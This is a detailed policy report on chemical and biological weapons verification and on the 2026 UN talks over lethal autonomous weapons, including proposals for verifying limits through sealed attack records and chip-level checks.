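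The destruction of these weapons is under way. OPCW teams verified in August that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria's state news agency announced on 26 November that a first missile had been destroyed (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that he doubts his country will ever have a completely accurate declaration (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

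The inspectors detected the false declaration within about a year. But the government that had hidden the missing weapons controlled where the inspectors went, so they could not find the weapons until a civil war ended that control.

The Novichok cases were harder still. Soviet chemists developed these nerve agents in secret, and Russia has never declared any. In March 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman died after coming across the discarded poison months later. British scientists identified the agent quickly, and two independent OPCW laboratories confirmed it.

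Novichoks were not on the schedules at the time. They were illegal anyway, because the general purpose criterion covers any poison meant to harm people, but governments had no duty to report them by name. The first change ever made to the schedules, which took effect in June 2020, added some Novichoks to Schedule 1. That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight, and tests in Germany, where he was treated, found a Novichok that was not among those added. *The CWC at 25* treats the case as evidence that lists fall behind a general ban.

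The OPCW has found tear gas on the battlefield in Ukraine. The CWC settled the dispute over tear gas in Vietnam by allowing it for police work and banning it as a method of warfare. Ukraine (2025) gave the Executive Council its own count of more than 9,905 cases of Russian munitions carrying hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and June 2025, and said that 2,591 of its soldiers had sought medical care. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW published three reports in which two laboratories, working separately, found the tear gas CS in grenades and soil that Ukraine had supplied from the front line. The United States, Germany and the Netherlands have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking gas from the First World War, but the three reports identified only CS.

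Governments must declare which riot control agents they hold, but the OPCW does not regularly inspect the holdings. Its Director-General admitted in 2025 that his staff therefore could not verify that countries used these chemicals only for policing.

In all three countries the evidence came from victims, battlefields or a change of government. Routine inspections did not find any of these weapons before somebody used them.

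### Naming the culprit

Until 2015, international teams in Syria could identify the chemicals used in an attack but had no authority to determine who had carried it out. That year the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify the attackers, and the team found that both government forces and insurgents had used chemical weapons. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate three times in late 2017.

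The CWC's parties then gave the OPCW the job of identifying who had used gas in Syria, which had been left to the Security Council. The OPCW decides by vote when it cannot reach consensus, and a special conference gave its staff this power in June 2018, after Britain pressed hard for it following the Salisbury poisoning. The staff's first report, in April 2020, attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. Syria refused the investigators entry until February 2025, so they worked from outside the country, using samples, witnesses and records.

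This power has limits. The OPCW confirmed what had poisoned Skripal but left it to Britain to accuse Russia, and British prosecutors have charged three men alleged to be Russian military intelligence officers. After Navalny was poisoned, Russia at first proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states used the treaty's formal procedure to ask Russia four questions. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them.

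The tear gas reports on Ukraine do not name a culprit either, because Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemicals. In July 2025 Ukraine requested an independent body that could name those responsible (RNZ, 2025). Both sides deny using chemical weapons. In July 2026 Russia accused Ukraine of firing chloropicrin munitions that January and April, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported (Aleshin, 2026). By November Russia was hoping that OPCW experts would visit in 2027, according to the newspaper Izvestia (Fenin, 2026). The OPCW has been in talks with Russia for more than a year about the terms, including legal protection for its staff.

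The OPCW's staff can do very little without a request from a member state. In 2025, Chad, Benin and Mauritania asked Sudan to explain allegations of gas use in its civil war, and diplomats continued to handle the matter. The Director-General reminded members that his staff had "no authority" to take up a case on their own.

### Punishing it

The parties can suspend a member's rights or refer a serious case to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. They have suspended rights once, when they took away Syria's vote in the OPCW in April 2021, four years after the attacks in the first report. The suspension was still in place in June 2026, when Türkiye asked for Syria's rights to be restored, although the government that had used the gas no longer existed.

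Individual governments also imposed punishments. The United States bombed Syrian targets after a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and again after a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. Syria's attacks continued after the first strikes, and it is less clear whether they stopped after the second. More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats over the Salisbury poisoning. In November 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council, which hurt its prestige but had no visible effect on the war in Ukraine. Syria's new authorities have detained eighteen suspects, including major generals, according to SNHR. The change of government made those arrests possible, though the inspectors' records may help convict the suspects.

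Punishment has improved much less than detection since the League of Nations protested on Ethiopia's behalf in 1935. But victims can now get help with protection, which Ethiopia lacked. Small countries in 1925 feared giving up gas and then facing an enemy that had it. The CWC offers such countries this help in place of the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Ukraine has received detection equipment and training for more than 250 specialists under this provision.

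The help and much of the work in Syria depend on voluntary contributions. In October 2025 the OPCW had to spend its entire cash reserve because members paid late. A year later Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans possession but has no inspections to check compliance. Like the CWC, it uses the general purpose criterion and requires parties to destroy their stocks. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where a guilty permanent member could veto any action.

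The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that hid the largest germ weapons programme in history and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

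Inspections may not explain the difference between the two treaties, because governments did not choose at random which weapon to inspect. Bernauer shows that they left inspections out of the germ treaty partly because they thought germs mattered less in war. The Soviet Union also would not have accepted intrusive inspections of anything in 1972, and by 1993 it no longer existed. A country willing to join the CWC was probably already more willing to disarm.

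Russia's record offers a closer comparison, because the same state inherited secret work on both chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors watched it destroy 40,000 tonnes of declared gas over some fifteen years. Russia did not declare its Novichok nerve agents, although a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had described the secret programme in a Moscow newspaper months before Russia signed the CWC. Inspections therefore seem to have made a large difference only to the weapons Russia admitted having. Routine inspections of germ laboratories might have missed Biopreparat in the same way, since its institutes had a civilian cover and Moscow would have written the declarations.

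In January 1991, under an agreement with the Soviet leadership, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts obstructed them and denied everything, but what the visitors saw convinced them that a weapons programme existed. They knew where to go because a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain in 1989. An inspection of a suspected site, guided by good intelligence, can succeed where a routine visit would probably fail. The CWC provides for such inspections, but its members have never used them. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets at risk.

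## Where do autonomous weapons and the talks about them stand at the end of 2026?

The ICRC called autonomous weapons "already a reality" in August 2026, and navies have used one, the Phalanx gun, for decades. Governments disagree more about newer, cheap drones that search a battlefield for vehicles or people. Several armies seem to have such drones. It is harder to establish whether one has killed anybody without a person choosing the target, because the evidence usually comes from manufacturers, who want to sell the drones, or from armies making claims about their enemies.

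### Libya in 2020

Campaigners often cite a case from the civil war in Libya. In March 2021 a panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo for the UN Security Council reported on fighting in 2020, when the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and their convoys. It said that the weapons involved included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

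The panel did not describe a particular strike by a Kargu-2 acting alone, or identify anyone killed by one, though some newspapers took its report to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The panel's use of the word "remotely" suggests that operators directed at least some of the attacks. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomy, but its chief executive said in 2021 that the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button. The panel showed that the drone had reached Libya, but how much its operators left to the software is still unknown.

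### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, most of it about drones that steer themselves only at the end of the flight. Both sides jam pilots' video links, and terminal guidance software lets a drone reach the target its pilot has marked even after the link fails.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported in March 2025 that this kind of automation raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Gains of that size give both armies a strong reason to automate more of the flight. But Bondar described full autonomy as something Ukraine was still working towards.

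On 1 June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against airfields deep inside Russia that housed long-range bombers. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, highlights the drones' terminal guidance. People chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish the attack without them. Ukraine's security service said afterwards that some drones had lost their signal and completed the mission along a planned route. This is good evidence that the machines acted alone at the moment of impact and that people had decided beforehand what they would hit.

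Two other cases come closer to a drone that picks its own target. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had already attacked some on a small scale without a human operator. If that is true, the Scout was an autonomous weapon in use, but no independent source published proof of a particular strike.

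In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. Its analysts had taken apart wrecks and found a powerful commercial processor of the kind that runs image recognition. The drone could therefore have had software for selecting targets, but the hardware is not evidence of what the software did in flight or whether a Russian operator was watching.

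### Software that recommends targets

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike, which is little time to check it. The army denied that it used artificial intelligence to identify militants and said the program was a database that analysts consulted. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because on either account a person approved the attack and a crew carried it out.

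Public statements often don't distinguish AI that helps choose targets from weapons that attack on their own. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots as saying that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was being deployed on the battlefield, a description that would cover Lavender. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), says that armies have used "AI-assisted weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, which could mean anything from a targeting database to a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself.

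The newest claims about the use of autonomous weapons are also the least specific. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports campaigners' claim that armies have tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza, which does not separate testing from use. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports as fact that countries are using weapons that can select targets and apply force by themselves, but that description fits the Phalanx. The evidence of what governments intend is firmer. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which strongly suggests that it does not expect to give up these weapons.

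### From informal meetings to a rolling text

Diplomats initially intended to get ahead of these weapons. The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss them, and according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then created the GGE, which first met in 2017.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The most important were that the existing law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Others dealt with legal reviews of new weapons, the risk that terrorists might acquire them, and the need to avoid hampering civilian technology. The principles did not ban any weapon, and the parties could accept them while disagreeing about whether new law was needed.

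Two years later the talks nearly stalled. At the review conference of December 2021, Switzerland (2021), speaking for sixteen governments, said the outcome of that year's expert meetings "disappointed us deeply". The conference kept the expert group going without a mandate to negotiate.

The group made more progress in 2023, when it agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and that they should limit how they use the others. These limits can cover the types of target, the area a weapon may search and how long it may operate. Diplomats call this combination of prohibitions and restrictions the two-tier approach.

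The first tier would change less than it appears to, because using a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal. Since 2021 the ICRC has wanted a broader ban that covers autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand or predict. That ban would prohibit some weapons that the United States and Russia consider lawful.

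In late 2023 the parties gave the group its mandate to draft elements of an instrument without deciding its legal form. The Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this wording a carefully crafted formula. In 2024 he combined governments' proposals into a single draft, the rolling text, and revised it during the talks. The group met formally for thirty days over three years.

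Some of the longest arguments were about single words. SIPRI reports that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of the weapons, arguing that the word was in the group's title and mandate. Others objected that an army might then claim the rules did not cover a weapon built to destroy vehicles. The December 2025 draft kept the word but also covered weapons that need not kill.

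In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 governments, including France, Germany and Pakistan, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text.

### The votes in New York and the 2026 deadline

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called on states to agree on new prohibitions and restrictions by the end of 2026. Their *Joint call* argued it was "not too late to take action" despite growing reports of testing and use.

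The Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its first resolution on the weapons a month later, which Atlas of Wars reported as a major step forward. That December the full Assembly approved the resolution by 152 votes to 4 and asked for a report, and the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views for it. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York, which took place the following May.

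The 2025 UN General Assembly resolution asked less of governments. The draft called on the CCW's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", and it passed in committee by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had voted for the two earlier resolutions, voted against this one with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Stop Killer Robots complained that the resolution only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and did not order more consultations.

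These votes show that few governments openly oppose discussing autonomous weapons, but supporting a discussion is much easier than accepting a ban. The Assembly could also start treaty negotiations by majority vote, which it has not done for autonomous weapons. It did so for nuclear weapons in 2016, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the resulting treaty. India and South Africa have warned against moving the subject elsewhere, although they disagree about much else.

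The deadline set by the UN and the ICRC was probably too ambitious for the CCW from the start. After they renewed their call in August 2026, its parties still had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### What the experts agreed on 4 September 2026

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised report. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had deleted a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in it because it sounded like treaty language, but changing it to "should" might have made existing legal duties look optional. He suggested that the paragraph might return in later negotiations.

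He had softened other wording too. An earlier draft had required users to ensure that they understood the weapon's likely effects, but the new one required only that these effects could be understood, because he thought understanding was difficult to guarantee. He also rewrote passages on national obligations because the participating states belonged to different treaties.

Switzerland called the draft a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further cuts could bring down the whole package. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion of the paragraph. Armenia wanted to add something on transfers of the weapons. Russia welcomed the draft but asked for more changes. The American delegate considered it a good basis for further talks but thought some of its statements of law needed correcting. Portugal and France pointed out that the delegates were not writing a treaty.

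The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The report contains an agreed description of the weapons and confirms that the law of war, including its prohibitions, applies to them. It requires human judgment and control to ensure their use is lawful, and lists measures to reduce risk from development to use. It also covers responsibility when something goes wrong. The following week, the chair told the parties that this was a "monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript, although the report is not binding.

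The requirement of human control is the most important of these elements, but it is loose. Italy explained that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". A pilot who approves each strike would meet that test, and so might a commander who sets a search area in the morning and lets the drones choose targets until dark, depending on how a government reads "indirectly". Panama complained that the report gave no practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control.

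France and the United States wanted different outcomes, but both said the group had not settled when a modification means a weapon needs a new legal review. For a weapon that runs on software, this question could come up with every update. France also wanted to discuss limits on systems that change the parameters of their own mission.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference, where the parties could turn the elements into a mandate to negotiate. On 22 October fifty governments, including Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, asked them to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that under the fifty governments' plan experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year.

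The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. Its supporters then weakened it step by step to win the support of Russia and the United States.

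| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
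| Saturday, about 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

By two in the morning the draft no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate". Delegates in the corridors said its representatives had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had said on Friday that delegates could not leave "with empty hands", and fear of that outcome probably explains the concessions. The experts' mandate had run out, so without a new decision they would have had no more meetings.

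Under the deal reached on 21 November, experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and will report in 2028. The instrument could be either a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC said it "regrets" the failure to agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are fair. The group is now to write an instrument itself, when previously it could only formulate elements for one that somebody else might write, but the consensus rule still applies at every step.

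### Who wanted what

| Government | What it wanted in the autumn of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol, negotiated within one year |
| France | A negotiating mandate in October; at the conference, a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | A negotiating mandate in October; at the conference, an "international instrument" |
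| Britain | A new mandate that could command broad support within the CCW; it did not join the October call |
| China | Further rules within the CCW, on terms acceptable to all |
| India | More time for discussion, and exchanges on how states apply the agreed elements |
| United States | Voluntary guidance on how existing law applies |
| Russia | More discussion in the CCW, but no new restrictions |

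The seven governments in the first row took the strongest position. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) says they led the push for a one-year timetable. Stanciuc reports that some of them softened their demands in the final hours.

The positions of France and Germany are harder to determine. They had joined the call for negotiations in October, but by November neither was insisting that the result be wholly binding. They may have been looking for wording that Russia and the United States could accept. They may also have been content with a weaker text, since their armies and arms companies have an interest in these weapons.

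Two anonymous EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, like the United States, had resisted binding rules. The diplomats were on the other side of the argument, but their account fits what some of these governments said in public. Britain has long said that existing law is adequate. In September Japan and South Korea praised the experts' report and asked to continue discussions in the CCW, but did not ask to negotiate a treaty.

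China has sounded friendlier to a treaty than Russia or the United States, but its support has been narrow. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would have left states free to develop them. It also defined the weapons so tightly that hardly any would qualify. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, a feature few militaries would want. In September 2026 the Chinese delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the Convention, which does not commit China to any particular rule.

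Before the conference, the ICRC said more than 70 states supported starting treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 during the conference, but according to Jurist that figure includes states that were only "open to" negotiating a binding instrument.

### The argument that existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty are right that autonomous weapons are already subject to law. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions to spare civilians. An officer who launches a weapon without knowing whether it can tell a tank from a bus may already be breaking these rules. Neither side disputes this, and the September report confirms it.

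Russia concludes that further restrictions would be premature. Its delegate told the September meeting these weapons had large advantages that could reduce harm to civilians. A machine that does not panic or seek revenge might make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. He accepted that people must control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. The United States takes a similar view of national responsibility and prefers sharing voluntary practices, partly because the technology is changing quickly.

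Supporters of a treaty answer that governments wrote the law for people who judge a particular attack at a particular time. The ICRC is mainly concerned that people who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike cannot make that judgment properly. Austria also objected in September that if every government interprets the old rules for itself, there will be a "myriad of national approaches".

The American position gives this objection some support. In September the American delegate said the experts needed more time on several subjects, including how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. If specialists could not settle that in three years, separate governments are unlikely to reach the same answer on their own. The United States concludes that the experts should keep talking. A treaty would not remove the difficulty either if it only banned weapons that are already unlawful. It would need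 a rule like the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which is the kind of rule the opponents refuse to negotiate.

### A way around the veto

Governments that want a treaty have one route left inside the Convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) described it before the conference. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agree, currently at least 65, he must convene a conference, open to all states, to negotiate the protocol. Russia could not stop that conference from meeting. Panama raised the idea in September and mentioned a paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that also referred to it.

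Russia could attend such a conference and argue that it still had a veto, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the Convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Supporters would also need more governments to commit formally, since only fifty joined the October call for a negotiating mandate.

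## Could limits on autonomous weapons be checked?

The CCW talks have hardly touched the question of who would check that states obey a treaty on autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS did not provide for declarations, inspections or a body to carry them out. The chair mentioned none of these when he summarised the final elements in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. Under the December draft, each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own suspected breaches.

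That draft did contain something close to a possession ban. It asked states not to make, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. States could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, much as the CWC lets them keep a little gas for research on protection. Nobody would have checked how many they kept. The chair seems to have removed the clause in September by deleting a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing.

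Negotiators also cut wording that would have helped investigators. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the references that were cut. Traceability means that people can reconstruct afterwards what a weapon did and on whose orders. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising a Washington Post report, says the United States and Russia also forced out a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. Türkiye stated for the record that the report from the talks did not oblige states to share source code or training data.

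The experts are to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and could still add verification to it. Løvold describes the instrument as having "no clear content". The CWC is the obvious model, but most of its verification tools depend on physical evidence.

### What the CWC's tools would find

The OPCW's inspectors start from what governments declare, and governments could declare drones too. The physicist Jürgen Altmann points to two European agreements on conventional forces under which states exchanged photographs of their weapons, along with the weight and gun calibre of their tanks. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes adding uncrewed weapons and their size to such exchanges. Other states would then know what armed drones a country had, but they would have to take its word on whether those drones could choose their own targets, because the same drone can attack under remote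 control or by itself, depending on its software.

A definition based on purpose would be harder to apply to software than to chemicals. The general purpose criterion relies partly on inspectors being able to measure how much of a chemical is held, but software can't be measured this way because one copy can serve ten drones or ten thousand. Software that recognises tanks also has permitted uses, such as alerting a pilot.

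Under the chair's reading, the September definition depends on what a system can do, which avoids the question of purpose. But an inspector would then have to show that a weapon is not capable of full autonomy, and many weapons already have most of the abilities that requires. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a paper for a group of scientists who campaign for limits on military robots, considered weapons that find, track and rank targets and then wait for a person's signal. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that converting one to full autonomy could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

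Routine visits would have the same problem. At a drone factory, inspectors could compare the number of motors, cameras and processors bought with the number of drones built, as they do with solvent at an ink factory. But the figures would balance whether or not the drones could find and attack targets on their own, because installing software uses no materials. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that inspectors could count chemical stocks and watch their destruction, while algorithms leave few physical traces.

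Inspectors could ask to read the software itself. Altmann thinks armed forces would find this much too intrusive, and that it would prove little because a state could upload a different version soon after the visit. A country that resumes making nerve gas needs equipment, ingredients and time, and may leave residues. An army with a stored copy of its autonomous software needs none of these, and could keep every drone under human control in peacetime and install that copy when war began. The update need not look suspicious, because the army would also have ordinary reasons to update its drones, such as a change in enemy jamming.

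Inspectors might instead detect the testing during visits. Gubrud and Altmann expected that an effective autonomous weapon would need large trials that a state could hardly hide, and Altmann wants observers to attend military manoeuvres. This argument was stronger in 2013, because an army at war can now try out new software in real attacks, which look much the same from the ground as attacks by piloted drones.

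Challenge inspections work best when the evidence is too big to move. Under the CWC, a state can take up to 108 hours to open a disputed site, far longer than anyone needs to delete a program. People who know about the software could be more useful than a visit, as the defector Pasechnik was in exposing Biopreparat. An engineer who left an autonomous weapons programme with a copy of the code would have direct evidence. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws requiring soldiers and citizens to report violations.

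Of the checks used for chemical weapons, verified destruction would probably lose the most value if applied to autonomous weapons. States declared 97 chemical weapons factories under the CWC and have verifiably destroyed most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty on advanced AI. A state that wants such a factory back must rebuild it, whereas a state that has deleted a program may have another copy, and nobody can prove that it has not. Altmann considers a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles the easiest kind to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and mounting points under the wings. But about 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024, and he did not expect those countries to give them up.

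Investigating alleged use carries over better, because investigators study one attack and need not search everything a state owns.

### A soil sample and a drone wreck

If two laboratories separately test soil from the crater of a suspected sarin attack, both find sarin or its breakdown products, and nobody has tampered with the sample, then somebody released sarin there. No army has a lawful reason to do so, so the result is close to proof of a breach. To show who released it, investigators also need munition fragments, witnesses or flight records, as the OPCW's team did in Syria.

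Another investigator has the wreck of a small drone that struck a vehicle. The parts may show the drone's model and manufacturer. They may include a processor powerful enough for image recognition, like the one Ukrainian analysts found in the Russian V2U. If the memory survived the explosion, the investigator may also recover the targeting software. All this is evidence of what the drone could do, but three different kinds of flight could leave the same wreck.

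| What happened in the flight | What the wreck would show | What complete records would show |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot marked the vehicle and steered the drone into it | Camera, radio, processor, perhaps targeting software | The pilot's video, the mark and the steering commands until impact |
| A pilot marked the vehicle, jamming cut the link, and the software finished the attack | The same | The mark and the order to attack, then a gap |
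| A commander set a search area, and the software chose the vehicle | The same | The search area and launch order, with no mark on this vehicle |

The software chose the target only in the last flight. Even if the investigator could prove this, it would not establish a breach, because the September report does not ban autonomous weapons as such. The investigator would still have to judge whether the commander who set the search area had exercised enough control, a judgment that isn't needed when sarin is found in the soil.

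A narrower ban, such as the one the ICRC proposes on autonomous weapons that target people, would make the wreck more useful as evidence. Recovered software containing a profile for recognising people and attacking them without an operator's approval would count strongly against the weapon's owner, whatever happened on that flight.

### Sealed records of each attack

The records in the table would belong to the army that flew the drone, which could alter them or invent them afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann designed a scheme to prevent this. They gave up on proving that a weapon cannot act alone, and proposed that states keep evidence that a person had ordered each attack. It would work like this:

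1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands given, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. Codes identify the operator and the responsible commander. Both might carry them on physical keys, without which the weapon does not work.
2. The station takes the part of the record leading up to the order to attack and computes its "hash", a short code that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.
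3. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to examination, stores the hash with the time of the order. The state keeps the record itself.
4. The station sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires. If the weapon fired before the order, the order cannot have caused the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically check the boxes and copy the hashes. If an attack later looks suspicious, they ask the state for the full record, compute its hash again and compare the two.

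The organisation would hold no military secrets, because the hashes mean nothing without the records. Altmann suggests that it wait months before requesting a record, so that the contents are no longer useful to the enemy. The organisation could pick attacks at random or follow up suspicious signs, such as a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could control. He expects the cost to be negligible, since armies already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks.

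An investigator with the wreck could use a surviving box to link the drone to a particular control station and order. Under a treaty that required a box, a drone without one would itself be a breach. This is an advantage over most of the CWC's tools, which are of little use when evidence is missing, though the investigator would still have to show which army had flown the drone.

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the station sealed it, but not that the operator thought carefully. An operator who approves every target the software suggests, after twenty seconds on each, still leaves a valid record, though the video would at least show how quickly they decided. Gubrud and Altmann would go further and require the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. Few armies that use AI to find targets would now agree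 to that.

Jamming is a more serious problem. A small attack drone destroys itself, and probably its glass box, when it hits. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station just before they attack, and that the station compute and store the hashes. But jamming tends to cut the link at that point. The records could then prove that a pilot had marked a vehicle, but not that the drone then hit the same one. Altmann lists self-destroying weapons and ways of cheating among the matters that still need work. In 2024 he was still calling for researchers to develop the boxes and test them, first in simulations.

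The scheme also needs the accused state to hand over its records. It could be as evasive as Russia was about Navalny's poisoning, and a government at war could claim that enemy fire had destroyed its servers. Random checks would help a little, because a state that repeatedly lost its records would attract suspicion.

Gubrud and Altmann did not expect to catch every violation. Their shorter paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argued that engagement records, routine inspections and national intelligence together would make cheating too risky to be worth its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Those benefits look less hypothetical now that terminal guidance has made drone attacks in Ukraine far more successful. Autonomy in choosing targets might not bring the same gain, but armies now have a good reason to test it.

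States could begin without a treaty. Altmann suggests that they could voluntarily record their attacks and leave hashes of the records with an intermediary they trust. An army could then use its records to refute a false accusation, which might persuade some governments that oppose binding rules.

### Checks built into chips

Some of the technical work on verifying AI agreements from 2025 and 2026 concerns data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, deals with rules on large-scale AI development. Data centres are much easier to check than autonomous weapons, because intelligence agencies probably know where the big ones are, while a drone's targeting software can run on one commercial processor inside the drone.

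*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers extending one data-centre method to weapons. The method would attach a device to an AI chip to provide reliable evidence of how people use the chip. On a drone, such a device might confirm which software was running and so detect an undeclared update, which would address the main objection to inspecting software.

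One major limitation is that a state could stop the verification and break its promise at any moment. The arrangement could still last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. The Geneva Protocol also relied on the threat of retaliation. The arrangement also leaves open how to turn a treaty promise into a rule that a device can check. This would be fairly easy for "no attack outside this area", but not possible for the December draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

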